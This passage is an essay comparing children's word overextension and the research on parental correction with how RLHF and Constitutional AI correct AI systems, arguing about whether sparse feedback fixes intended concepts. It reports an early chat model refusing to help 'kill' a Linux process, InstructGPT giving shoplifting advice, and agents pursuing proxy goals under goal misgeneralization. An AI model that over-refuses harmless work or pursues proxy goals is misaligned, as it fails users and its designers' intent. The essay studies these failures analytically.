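# Can sparse corrective feedback pin down the concepts an AI system is meant to learn?

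## The question and the argument that correction is not enough

People teach both children and AI systems partly by telling them when they have gone wrong. A parent corrects a toddler's word, and a company pays raters to judge a chatbot's answers, then trains the chatbot on their judgments. The teacher wants the learner to acquire a general concept, such as "dog" or "harmful request", but can comment only on particular cases, and on very few of those the learner will meet. Researchers who study child language have long disputed whether so few corrections can pin down the concept. It has become a practical question in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their makers intend.

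Suppose a toddler has learned "dog" from the family's spaniel and a neighbour's terrier. She calls a horse "dog", and her father says, "No, that's a horse." Psychologists call her error overextension, the use of a word for more things than adults use it for. *Overextension in Early Language Development* (Rescorla, 1980) lists the use of "dog" for a range of animals among the overextensions that recur from child to child. The father's correction rules out the idea that every four-legged animal is a dog. But at least four other ideas fit everything the child has heard about the spaniel, the terrier and the horse, and they give different answers about the next animal she meets.

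| What "dog" might mean to the child | Cat | Goat | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | no | no | no |
| Four-legged animals other than horses | yes | yes | yes |
| Four-legged animals much smaller than a horse | yes | yes | no |
| Animals that live in people's houses | yes | no | no |

The AI case depends on the word "kill", which in computing means to stop a running program, or process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces an exchange in which an early chat model, asked how to kill a Linux process, declined to help anyone "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Suppose raters mark the system down for that refusal and also for helping with a request to kill a person. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, uses the same contrast. Again, several concepts fit both corrections.

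| What "harmful request" might mean to the system | Killing weeds in a garden | Killing someone in a video game | Stealing from a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests whose fulfilment would wrong or injure someone | no | no | yes |
| Requests with a violent word, unless "process" follows it | yes | yes | no |
| Requests for violence against living things | yes | no | no |
| Requests for violence against people, real or fictional | no | yes | no |

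Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, which is close to the second row. Lambert notes that these refusals have become less common, and that both training and the standing instructions a company places before each conversation contributed to them. The example matters for its structure, which does not depend on how often any current system makes this mistake.

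A *concept* is a way of sorting cases into those that fall under a word or rule and those that do not. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* treats it as a function that returns true or false for every case in some larger set. The *extension* of a concept is the set of all cases that fall under it, including cases nobody has met. The *intended concept*, shown in the top row of each table, is the one the teachers or trainers want the learner to acquire. A *proxy concept*, shown in the lower rows, is a different concept that agrees with the intended one on all or nearly all the training cases. A *correction* is any signal, given after the learner acts, that the act was wrong or worse than another. Corrections are *sparse* when they cover a very small share of the cases on which the learner will have to act.

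### How people correct AI systems

Preference learning, which engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such comparisons, the developers train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater chooses an answer scoring d points above the other is 1/(1 + e^−d), which gives 50 per cent for equal scores and about 88 per cent for a two-point lead. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these new answers, so a limited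 number of comparisons can shape behaviour on any prompt. The number is limited because human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the price of one in 2026 at around a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a judgement by another AI model.

A critique is a correction in words that says what is wrong with an output and often why, whereas a comparison leaves out the reason for the choice. The critic may be a person or a model. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced and Lambert summarises, people write a list of principles. The model answers a prompt, checks its answer against a principle (one asks whether the answer encourages violence) and rewrites it. It repeats the check and rewrite several times, and the developers then train it on the final versions. Later, a model reads two answers alongside a principle and chooses the one that fits it better. These choices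 train a reward model just as human comparisons would, so part of the verbal criticism reaches the system as a score.

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, propose that preference learning does for a language model roughly what conversational feedback does for a child. Their proposal opposes a long tradition, following Noam Chomsky, that gave feedback little or no role in language learning. The analogy is limited because a child hears corrections while still learning to talk, whereas a model gets them after training on far more text than any person encounters. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has therefore already learned a great deal before corrections begin to select among concepts.

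### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on correction runs as follows.

1. After a limited number of corrections, several concepts still fit them all.
2. Corrections fall only where someone looked and could recognise an error, so the untested cases differ systematically from the tested ones.
3. Nothing in the learner reliably favours the intended concept among those that fit.

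Therefore the learned concept departs from the intended one in patterned ways: the errors follow a rule, and they gather where nobody checked.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If only one concept fitted a set of accurate corrections, it would be the intended one, regardless of which cases were corrected or which concepts the learner favoured. If several concepts fitted, trainers could still rule out most bad proxies by checking a random sample of the cases the system will meet. A given concept that errs on 5 per cent of those cases has a chance of only 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, of passing 100 checks. Those checks may cover a minute share of a million cases, so sparseness alone does not establish the conclusion. A learner that favoured the intended concept would also choose it, however unevenly the corrections covered the cases. Even with all three premises, the conclusion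 is only probable, because a learner with no preference could choose the intended concept by chance. That chance falls as the number of concepts that fit the corrections grows.

A toy problem from *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* shows how several concepts can fit the same feedback. The learner must work out on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport, using six attributes of the day such as sky, air temperature and wind. It may consider only concepts that require particular values for some attributes and ignore the others. There are 973 distinct concepts of this kind, and four labelled days, three that Aldo enjoyed and one that he did not, rule out all but six. For a sunny, warm day with weak wind, three of the six predict that he will enjoy the sport and three predict that he will not.

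That even split also suggests a reply, because asking about exactly that day eliminates half the surviving concepts, whatever the answer. A defender of correction can therefore deny premise 1 in practice, by arguing that well-chosen questions can replace a great many haphazard ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to training a robot arm. The robot works out from a person's demonstrations which features the person taught well and which they neglected, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a bystander. It then asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in the neglected feature, and tells them what to attend to. In simulation, starting the questions from this diagnosis beat the standard way of choosing them by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few questions. But the method assumes that somebody has supplied a list of candidate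 features. The robot cannot ask about a distinction missing from that list, and nobody has a complete list for a concept like harm.

Premise 2 rests on the ordinary fact that teachers overlook things. Merker and colleagues describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen, keeping it well clear of the stove but not consistently away from people, because nobody can attend to everything at once. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, simulated how such blind spots mislead a learner that ignores them. Their walker prefers one goal but often settles for the other because it does not realise that some walls have passable gaps. A learner that assumed the walker knew every route concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred the goal it visited more often. A learner that also estimated what the walker had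 noticed got the preference right.

Training adds another gap. Raters compare answers from one version of a system, but optimization then produces a version that gives different answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the reward model therefore ends up scoring answers in regions where the comparisons constrain it poorly. Other gaps come from changes in the world. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings in restaurants. Nothing in its training could separate "where Alice prefers" from "in a restaurant", because no situation had yet arisen in which the two differed.

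The natural reply is to train the system in more varied situations. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world collected apples and picked up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and switched to apples. Broader training removed the fault, but only because the experimenters knew which circumstance to vary. Shah and colleagues identify the core difficulty as the need to anticipate the relevant variety before the system encounters it. For errors that people cannot recognise even when examining them directly, they suggest having other models help with the judging.

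Premise 3 concerns the learner's bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one concept to another when both fit the data. Every learner needs some bias. Aldo's problem has 96 possible days, and if a learner allowed every possible set of days as a concept, then after any number of examples, exactly half the concepts that fit them would include any given new day. artint.info's *7.6 Limitations*, part of an AI textbook, concludes more generally that a learner without a bias can learn nothing from data. Learners are usually biased towards the simplest concept that fits, but which concept is simplest depends on how the learner represents its cases. For a system that represents requests mainly by their vocabulary, "contains a violent word" is a simpler concept than "would injure someone".

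Premise 3 is therefore a claim about particular learners, and the reply is that modern learners already favour the right concepts. In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), for example, demonstrations that keep a coffee cup away from a laptop fit "avoid laptops" as well as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". *GIFT* gave a language model descriptions of behaviour with and without the preference, asked it what purpose explained the difference, and used its answer to decide which new objects to treat as equivalent to the old ones. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name. This is good evidence that a language model's background knowledge can favour the intended concept when the intention is common sense, but it is weaker evidence for concepts such as honesty, where people dispute the boundary cases.

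The argument also assumes that the learner must settle on one concept. Shah and colleagues discuss systems that keep every concept that fits the feedback and defer to a person where those concepts disagree. Such a system would ask before refusing the gardener. But it might also ask about nearly everything, because if enough concepts remain, two of them will disagree on almost any case.

### Misgeneralization and its neighbours

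The argument predicts *misgeneralization*, in which a system behaves competently on new cases but follows a proxy concept instead of the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin lay at the end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had been following "reach the end", or something equivalent, all along.

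An agent that lacks ability fails differently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained beside an expert that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and could no longer do this or any other task. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle but followed the bot and accumulated penalties. Random error is different from both because it follows no rule, and it can do less harm. An agent moving at random would have scored far better than the one that followed the bot.

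A badly stated objective is harder to tell apart from misgeneralization. With a badly stated objective, the feedback itself rewards the wrong thing, whereas misgeneralization can follow from feedback that was correct in every case. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store although its makers had trained it to be harmless. Perhaps raters had seldom judged such questions, and the model had learned from innocent ones to be informative. But the raters also had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. This can easily happen in preference learning, where a reward model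 can misgeneralize from accurate comparisons, for instance by mistaking length for quality. Its scores then become a badly stated objective for the system trained on them.

More practice helps a system that lacks ability, and better instructions to raters help when the feedback was wrong. Neither necessarily changes a proxy concept that already agrees with every correction, and added skill can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with a biased internal measure of success, so a more accurate model of the world only makes it better at reaching the wrong goal.

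## How children overextend words and what narrows them

Children's early words can help test the third premise, that nothing in the learner reliably favours the intended concept. When a child uses a word too broadly, the extra things she applies it to are a clue to which concepts she finds natural. Researchers have also tracked some of these words until children narrowed them to their adult meanings.

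Rescorla counted any use of a word that conflicts with conventional adult reference as an overextension, even if what the child means is sensible. The opposite error is underextension, using a word for fewer things than adults do. Gershkoff-Stowe, Connell and Smith (2006), in *Priming overgeneralizations in two- and four-year-old children*, give the example of a child who uses "shoe" for his own sneakers but not for his mother's high heels. Parents have much less chance to correct this error, because a child who fails to call something a shoe has usually said nothing wrong.

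A child who calls a horse "dog" may do so for several reasons. Her concept of a dog may include horses, which is a category error and the only case in which she holds a proxy concept. She may know that the horse is something else but borrow "dog" for want of a better word. Or she may know the word "horse" and retrieve the wrong word by mistake. Elsen (1994) describes another cause in one German-speaking child, who sometimes used a wrong word because the right one was still too hard to pronounce. What a child can learn from "No, that's a horse" depends on the cause. If she has the wrong concept, she can learn something about where the category "dog" ends, whereas if she borrowed the word she learns only a name, and if she retrieved the wrong word she learns nothing new.

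### Six diaries

Rescorla followed six first-born children, three boys and three girls, from about 12 months until they were 18 to 20 months old. She trained their mothers to write down each new word with the object and the situation, and to keep recording new uses until the child's use of the word settled. She examined every recorded use of roughly the first 75 words each child learned. She classed a word as overextended after a single incorrect use, however often the child had used it correctly. Even so, the children overextended only 149 of 445 words, or one third. Twelve common words (*car*, *truck*, *shoe*, *hat*, *Dada*, *baby*, *apple*, *cheese*, *ball*, *cat*, *dog* and *hot*) accounted for 37 per cent of the 149. Most children learn these words early, which helps to explain why older diaries mention their overextension so often.

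Rescorla sorted 190 overextended uses into three types.

| Type | What the child does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical overinclusion | Names something from the same broader category | "truck" for a bus | 55% |
| Analogical overextension | Names something similar from a different category | "comb" for a centipede | 19% |
| Predicate statement | Comments on something connected with the word | "doll" for the empty place where the doll usually lies | 25% |

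The predicate statements are hardly classification errors. A child who says "doll" at an empty crib probably means that the doll is gone, and a child with more grammar would say so. Nearly all the other overextensions are based on some similarity in kind, appearance, use or feeling.

One boy's use of "clock" shows how such a pattern can arise. Within a month he had extended the word from a picture of a cuckoo clock to watches, meters, dials, bracelets, a buzzing radio and a chevron-shaped medallion on the dishwasher. Rescorla traced this to four features the boy had encountered in his parents' clocks and watches before he ever said the word: ticking, a dial, buzzing and being worn on the wrist. He treated any one of these as enough to make something a clock, which adults would not do. He later used the word only for clocks and watches.

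The children often used a word normally or too narrowly before overextending it. They did so for at least a month with 63 per cent of the overextended words among each child's first 25. A month of correct use was therefore poor evidence of how a child would apply the word to the next new object.

The diaries show children narrowing individual words, but not clearly overextending less overall. Children overextended 45 per cent of their first 25 words, 35 per cent of the next 25 and 20 per cent of the last 25, but the diaries ended soon after the last words appeared, so the children had less time to overextend them. In most months the children were overextending about a quarter of the words they were using, and Rescorla saw no general decline in categorical overinclusions during the study. But four children who used "hot" for cold things and for forbidden or frightening objects, as well as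 for hot ones, were all using it correctly by the end.

The study covered six children, most of whom had college-educated parents, and as a group they talked somewhat early. Nobody formally checked the mothers' records for accuracy. Rescorla regarded her figure of one third as probably a maximum, because she had questioned the mothers repeatedly about errors.

### Wrong words and wrong concepts

A child's speech is an uncertain guide to what she understands. Rescorla describes children who picked out a strawberry when they heard the word and called it "apple" within minutes. One child responded correctly to five or more vehicle names but called all the vehicles "car". Neither mistake shows that the child's concept of an apple or a car was too wide. To test that, a researcher has to say the word and see which objects the child accepts. Some children failed this test, for example by choosing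 a toy train when asked for a car.

In *Who is 'Daddy' revisited*, Thomson and Chapman (1977) asked five children aged 21 to 27 months to name pictures and to point to pictures on request, following four overextensions in each child. They rejected both the idea that a few fixed features define an overextended word and the idea that children deliberately use words they know to be wrong. They thought a good account would have to allow for unstable concepts, failures of recall and the way parents had accepted or rejected each word.

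Fremgen and Fay (1980) disputed the method and attributed overextension to retrieval: a child may understand a word properly and still fail to find it when speaking. Chapman and Thomson (1980) replied to them in *What is the source of overextension errors in comprehension testing of two-year-olds?* Mervis and Canada (1983) answered both papers in *On the existence of competence errors in early comprehension*, arguing that some errors are competence errors, which come from the child's concept rather than a momentary lapse.

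A pointing task can make a child's concept look narrower or wider than it is. A child who thinks that both dogs and horses are "dogs" may still point to the dog because it is the better example, and so seem to have the adult concept. A child who has the adult concept may point to the horse if the researcher shows no dog and seems to want an answer. Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, measured where 99 children looked when they heard "dog", "cat" or "cow", and included trials in which nothing matched the word. When a matching puppet was present, the children preferred it, which they would do whether their concept was the adult one or somewhat too wide.

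Gelman, Croft and colleagues (1998), in *Why is a pomegranate an apple?*, gave children a task that also let them indicate which things were *not* apples or dogs. They tested 49 children in three groups, with average ages of about 2, 2½ and 4½. The children's naming mistakes were overwhelmingly with objects that matched the word in both shape and kind. In comprehension, more of their mistakes were based on shape alone or kind alone. Naming produced more errors than comprehension only in the two younger groups. Since children made mistakes even when they did not have to find a word, trouble retrieving words cannot explain all of their errors.

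Children sometimes misname an object because they have just said the name of something similar. Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues asked 18 two-year-olds to name three pictures and then a solid object. Before seeing a cake, for example, some children had named a drum and others a cup. The children gave the object the name of the similar-looking thing they had just named on 9 per cent of trials with familiar objects and 13 per cent with unfamiliar ones. They used the corresponding name they had not just said on only 4 per cent. In a second experiment, with invented objects and 30 two-year-olds, the name of a close look-alike made up 42 per cent of responses when the children had just said it and 21 per cent after unrelated pictures. A child may therefore call the same object by different names on the same afternoon without any change in her concepts.

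### Predicting the wrong word

*A computational theory of child overextension* (Ferreira Pinto and Xu, 2020) presents a model that predicts which wrong word a child will choose when she wants to talk about something she has no word for, such as a balloon.

1. For each noun she knows, measure how far the thing it normally names is from a balloon on three scales: their places in a taxonomy of kinds, their appearance in photographs, and how closely people associate them.
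2. Combine the three distances into one, *d*, by adding their squares and taking the square root.
3. Turn the distance into a similarity, e^(−d²/h), where *h* controls how fast similarity falls as distance grows.
4. Multiply the similarity by how often the noun occurs in speech between young children and their caretakers, on the assumption that common words are easier to retrieve.
5. Divide by the total for all the nouns she knows, which gives the probability that she will choose this one.

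Suppose, using invented numbers, that "ball" has a similarity of 0.6 to a balloon, "apple" has a similarity of 0.3, and "ball" is four times as common. Multiplying similarity by frequency gives a ratio of 8 to 1, so a child choosing between the two words would say "ball" about 89 per cent of the time.

The three scales correspond to Rescorla's three types. Ferreira Pinto and Xu took the taxonomy from a lexical database, the visual distances from an image-recognition network and the associations from a large survey of word associations. They tested the model on 236 recorded overextensions from eight studies, about half of which came from Rescorla's work. The vocabulary contained 317 nouns that children say by 30 months. For each overextension, they removed the correct word and had the model rank the rest. The word the child used was among the top five in 55 per cent of cases, against 12 per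 cent when the ranking used frequency alone. They fitted only one number, *h*, to the data.

Frequency and the three scales all improved the model's fit. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, the model scored 2,471 with frequency alone, 1,817 with frequency and the best single scale, 1,646 with the best pair added instead, and 1,592 with all three. With the three scales but not frequency, it scored 1,812. The 55 per cent may understate the model's success, because predictions such as "tiger" for a jaguar counted as wrong if no researcher had recorded a child saying them.

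To model comprehension, Ferreira Pinto and Xu kept the same similarities but had the simulated child hear a word and choose among the objects in view. They treated each object as equally likely beforehand instead of using frequency. They simulated an earlier experiment by McDonough (2002) without refitting *h*. The model named early-learned nouns correctly 68 per cent of the time and later ones 30 per cent. In comprehension it chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, even with a distractor from the same domain, such as a hippo beside a pig. Real children showed the same gap between speaking and understanding, but they made more comprehension errors than the model.

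The model's success makes an overextended word weaker evidence that a child has learned a proxy concept. Its taxonomy and word associations come from adults, so it reproduces many of children's errors using largely adult judgments of which things are alike. Ferreira Pinto and Xu acknowledge that children's own concepts may differ from these judgments. But a child could make the same errors with adult concepts and too few words, so the comprehension errors that Gelman and colleagues found are better evidence of wrong concepts than the much more numerous errors in speech.

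### What adults do that shrinks the category

The psycholinguist Eve Clark proposed that children narrow a word's meaning by adding requirements for its use. Ferreira (2019) illustrates this with a child whose only requirement for "dog" is four legs, so she also applies the word to a squirrel. As she adds requirements, she stops using it for squirrels and other animals. Clark's account does not explain what leads the child to add the right requirements.

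Mervis and Mervis (1988), in *Role of adult input in young children's category evolution*, compared the effects of an adult simply using the right word, correcting the child's word, and demonstrating the attributes that put the object in its adult category. If a child calls a round money box "ball", for example, her mother might drop a coin through the slot. The researchers observed mothers and toddlers over time and regularly tested what the children said and understood. Demonstrations mattered most, and purely verbal input at first played only a minor part. However, the mothers chose when to demonstrate, and they may have done so mostly when a child was already curious about the relevant attribute, so the child's curiosity might account for some of the change.

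Banigan and Mervis (1988) dealt with this problem by running an experiment, published as the second part of the same work. They chose objects that 56 two-year-olds were including under the wrong word, and taught the children the right names in one of four ways:

- the name, a physical demonstration and a verbal description of the important attributes, which worked best;
- the name and a physical demonstration, which came second;
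- the name and a verbal description, which was not effective;
- the name alone, which was not effective either.

A two-year-old who hears "That's a bank, you put money in it" may therefore learn little until somebody puts money in it. The experiment ranked four ways of presenting the adult name, but did not test an adult who only said "no".

Chapman (1984) studied correction directly in *Inappropriate word usage in young children*. She followed four children for ten months, starting at 9 or 10 months old, and focused on the words *ball*, *car*, *dog*, *hat* and *kitty*. When a child used one of these for a similar but wrong object, the experimenter accepted the word, corrected it and supplied a name, or corrected it and added an explanation. Correction with an explanation generally appeared to help the children learn the right name most, followed by correction with a name, then acceptance.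 Chapman, Leonard and Mervis (1986) reported the same order in *The effects of feedback on young children's inappropriate word usage*. Their article probably draws on the same research, so it adds little independent support.

With four children, differences between individuals or words could easily affect the order. The comparison between correction with a name and acceptance is also confounded. A child whose word the experimenter accepts presumably hears neither "no" nor the right name, so her slower progress may come from not hearing the name. None of these studies isolates the effect of being told that a word was wrong.

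The studies' findings on explanations also seem to conflict. Chapman found that explanations helped children under two, whereas Banigan and Mervis found that verbal descriptions did not help two-year-olds without a demonstration. Chapman's experimenter may have pointed to or handled the relevant part while explaining it. Repetition over months may also have worked where a short course of teaching could not. Either way, correction seems to help when it shows the child *why* the object belongs in another category, in a form she can understand at her age.

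### What children do for themselves

Children also narrow a word's meaning by learning related words. Once a child knows "horse", that word competes with "dog" whenever she sees a horse. Psychologists call this pre-emption. *The retreat from overgeneralization in child language acquisition*, a review by Ambridge, Pine and colleagues, finds support for it and covers grammatical errors such as "sitted" as well as words. Pre-emption may explain how a category can shrink without a correction for each mistaken member, since a child who learns what horses are doesn't need to be told that each one is not a dog.

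A child who learns the right word for an object may still apply the old, overextended word to it. For *Patterns of object–name extension in production*, Chapman and Mervis (1989) visited four children twice a week for four to six months, until they were about 19 months old, and asked them to name specially chosen objects. In most cases the old and new categories overlapped at first, so the same object could fall under both words. A parent who hears a child say "horse" correctly therefore cannot conclude that she no longer counts horses as dogs.

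Children would separate the words faster if they assumed that each object has only one everyday name (mutual exclusivity). Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word learning strategy*, showed infants a familiar object, such as a car, beside an unfamiliar one, and used an invented word such as "dax". The oldest infants looked more at the unfamiliar object, as if they reasoned that the familiar one already had a name. The 16-month-olds showed no preference, and the 14-month-olds looked more at the familiar object. Yet Banigan and Mervis concluded that the two-year-olds they studied did not yet follow mutual exclusivity.

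The two results need not conflict, because Halberda's task requires the child to decide which object a new word refers to, while Banigan and Mervis's would require her to give up a word she already has for the object. She might be able to do the first long before the second, and the overlap that Chapman and Mervis found is some evidence for this.

Children also rely on shape. It was the most common basis in Clark's classification of 45 overextensions from diaries, but animals that share a shape usually share much else, which makes the effect of shape hard to isolate. Samuelson and Smith (2005), in *They call it like they see it*, avoided this problem by using invented objects. They let 21 two-year-olds play with the objects for a few minutes and recorded 48 spontaneous names. Adults then tried to match the names to the objects, with some seeing only the objects' shapes and others only their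 colours or textures. The matches showed that shape had prompted the names. The children probably did not believe that the objects really were what they called them, so the result shows which likeness brings a word to mind.

Shape also guides how children apply newly learned words. In *Infants’ reliance on shape to generalize novel labels*, Graham and Poulin-Dubois taught 73 infants names for new animals or vehicles, and the infants relied on shape over colour when applying the names to other examples. Researchers disagree about why. Some think children learn to attend to shape because the names they already know tend to follow it, although Samuelson and Smith found signs of the habit from the time children start to say words. Booth and Waxman (2002) argue instead that infants use conceptual information about the kind of thing they are naming, and that automatic attention to appearance cannot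 explain word learning.

Whatever its source, a good bias lets a learner generalize from a few examples. Northwestern's *Infants can use a few labeled examples* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds saw six objects from an unfamiliar category. Children who heard a name for only the first two learned the category as well as those who heard it for all six, while those who heard no name failed to learn it. The four unnamed objects evidently helped once the children had learned from the first two what to look for.

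Premise 3 is therefore too strong for children learning everyday nouns. A learner with no preference among the concepts that fit would make scattered errors, whereas children mostly overextend words to closely related or similar-looking things, and never overextend most of their early words. The errors also go away eventually, since adults do not call horses "dogs". But similarity favours the intended concept only because adult names for objects mostly follow similarity too. When a name does not, as with a money box shaped like a ball, the same preference causes the mistake, and the child needs to hear the name and see a demonstration to get past it. Harm is more like the money box, because similar requests can differ in whether they are harmful, as the requests to "kill" a process or a person showed.

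## Whether children get corrections and use them

A child who says "mouses" makes much the same mistake as one who calls a horse "dog". She has found a pattern that fits most of what she hears, adding *-s* for more than one, and applied it too widely. Linguists call forms like "mouses" and "comed" *overregularizations*, and they have argued for decades about whether parents' corrections get rid of them. The argument is about *direct negative evidence*, a signal that a particular case does not fall under the concept, which here means a signal that a particular form or sentence is not English.

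Correction can teach children grammar only if three conditions hold. Parents have to correct their children. The corrections have to follow errors more often than they follow correct speech, since otherwise they carry no information. Children have to notice the corrections and change what they say as a result. Whether children need correction depends on a fourth condition, that their errors would persist without it. If only this condition fails, correction works, but something else would have worked too.

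### Explicit correction

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found no connection between the grammar of children's sentences and whether parents told them the sentences were right or wrong. Parents also misunderstood ungrammatical sentences no more often than grammatical ones. Parents often respond to whether a remark is true. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) gives the example of a child who said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and was told "That's right."

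Linguists built a large argument on this finding. Suppose a child's grammar allows everything that English allows, and "comed" as well. Every correct sentence she hears fits that grammar, so hearing more of them will never show her the mistake. If nobody tells her that "comed" is wrong, something in her own mind has to stop her from adopting such a grammar or lead her to abandon it. Many theorists concluded that children are born with constraints on the grammars they will consider. Morgan and colleagues are sympathetic to that conclusion, but they call the evidence for its premise, that children aren't corrected, slim. The evidence consisted of a few anecdotes, Brown and Hanlon's study, and the fact that nobody had clearly shown where the corrections were.

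One of the anecdotes, which David McNeill published in 1966, shows how an explicit correction can fail. A mother repeatedly told her child to say "nobody likes me" instead of "nobody don't like me". The child eventually said "Nobody don't likes me", adding the missing *-s* but keeping the double negative, which was the more important error. The correction fitted at least these two ideas about what was wrong and did not show which one to fix.

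### Reformulations

Later researchers looked for less explicit corrections from parents. For example, a child says "See ball", and her father answers "See the ball". This is a *reformulation*, a reply that repeats what the learner said and corrects the error without pointing it out. In 1984 Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman confirmed Brown and Hanlon's result for explicit comments, but found that parents repeated ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones. Parents of the youngest children in their study repeated 21 per cent of the ungrammatical sentences, counting exact repetitions as well as reformulations. In 1988 Bohannon and Stanowicz, using a narrower definition, found that adults reformulated 15 per cent of children's errors.

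Parents often check what a child means by saying it back in the usual form. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, make the fullest case that these reformulations work as corrections. They studied five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. They argue that because the child's version and the adult's differ in form but not in meaning, the child can infer that the adult is correcting them and can see exactly where the error is. Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024), in *Of Mouses and Mans*, report that the parents in Chouinard and Clark's study reformulated almost half of their children's errors.

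The rates vary partly because parents reformulate some errors much more than others. Morgan and colleagues used transcripts of three American children Brown had studied, Adam, Eve and Sarah. When the children left out "a" or "the", adults supplied the missing word or an equivalent in 35 to 41 per cent of their replies. When the children got the auxiliary verb wrong in a question, as in "What dat come from?", adults supplied the correct form in 26 per cent of replies to Eve but only 8 per cent to Adam and 6 per cent to Sarah.

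Families also differ in what their replies indicate. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, describe an earlier analysis of the same three children, which covered overregularizations and errors in questions. Adam's ungrammatical sentences tended to bring expansions and requests for clarification, and Eve's brought expansions and partial repetitions. Sarah heard all these kinds of reply more often after correct sentences. A child would therefore have to work out which replies her own parents tended to give after errors before she could learn from them. The link between errors and replies also weakened as the children grew older, although they continued to make errors.

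So parents do give signals that track errors, but unevenly.

### How much one reply tells a child

Gary Marcus objected in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993) that such signals are too weak to be useful. He called them "noisy feedback" because parents give the same replies to correct and incorrect sentences, only at different frequencies. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical, and children do not repeat sentences that often.

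A simple calculation gives a figure of similar size. Suppose parents repeat 20 per cent of wrong sentences, close to what Hirsh-Pasek and her colleagues found, and 10 per cent of right ones, an invented number. Each repetition then doubles the odds that the sentence is wrong, and each failure to repeat it lowers them by a ninth. A child who starts with even odds and says a wrong sentence 100 times will typically hear it repeated 20 times, which leaves her about 99 per cent sure that it is wrong. She could learn faster by pooling the replies to different sentences that share an error, but then she would have to guess which error they share.

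The result depends heavily on which reply the child attends to, as counts from Waller and colleagues show. They searched a large archive of recorded conversations for irregular plurals such as "mice", "feet" and "children", and found 3,397 attempts by 227 children. Their main analysis covers the 151 children under five and the replies of parents and grandparents. These children produced 2,418 plurals, of which 197, or about 8 per cent, were overregularized.

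| What the adult did next | After 2,221 correct plurals | After 197 errors | Chance that the child had made an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the child's plural | 855 | 32 | 3.6% |
| Used a different form of the plural | 3 | 50 | 94.3% |
| Neither | 1,363 | 115 | 7.8% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which here means dividing the errors in each row by all the cases in that row. Before the adult replies, the chance of an error is 8.1 per cent. A repetition lowers it to 3.6 per cent and a reformulation raises it to 94.3 per cent. For a child who has no idea whether "mouses" is right, and so starts at 50 per cent, one repetition lowers the chance of an error only to about 30 per cent, because adults also repeated 32 of the errors. One reformulation raises it to more than 99 per cent, because adults reformulated 25 per cent of errors and only 0.14 per cent of correct plurals.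 The 0.14 per cent figure is based on three cases (two adults said "childrens" and one said "feets"), so the signal is clearly strong but its exact strength is uncertain.

At these rates, a child who recognised reformulations would have to say "mouses" about four times, on average, to hear one that was almost conclusive evidence of the error. So noise is not the main obstacle for irregular plurals. Marcus's figure applies to replies that parents also give quite often to correct speech.

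Waller and colleagues nevertheless call the information in reformulations modest. They found that, averaged over all the plurals, knowing whether the adult reformulated each one reduces an observer's uncertainty about whether it was correct from 0.407 bits to 0.335. Someone who guessed that every plural was correct would be right 91.9 per cent of the time, and knowing about reformulations would raise that to 93.8 per cent. The average gain is small because three-quarters of the errors get no reformulation, though the reformulations that do occur are very informative to the child.

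The child also has to notice that the adult's form differs from her own. If she notices only that the adult repeated her word in some form, she gets almost no evidence that she made an error, because adults did this after 42 per cent of errors and 39 per cent of correct plurals.

### Whether children notice

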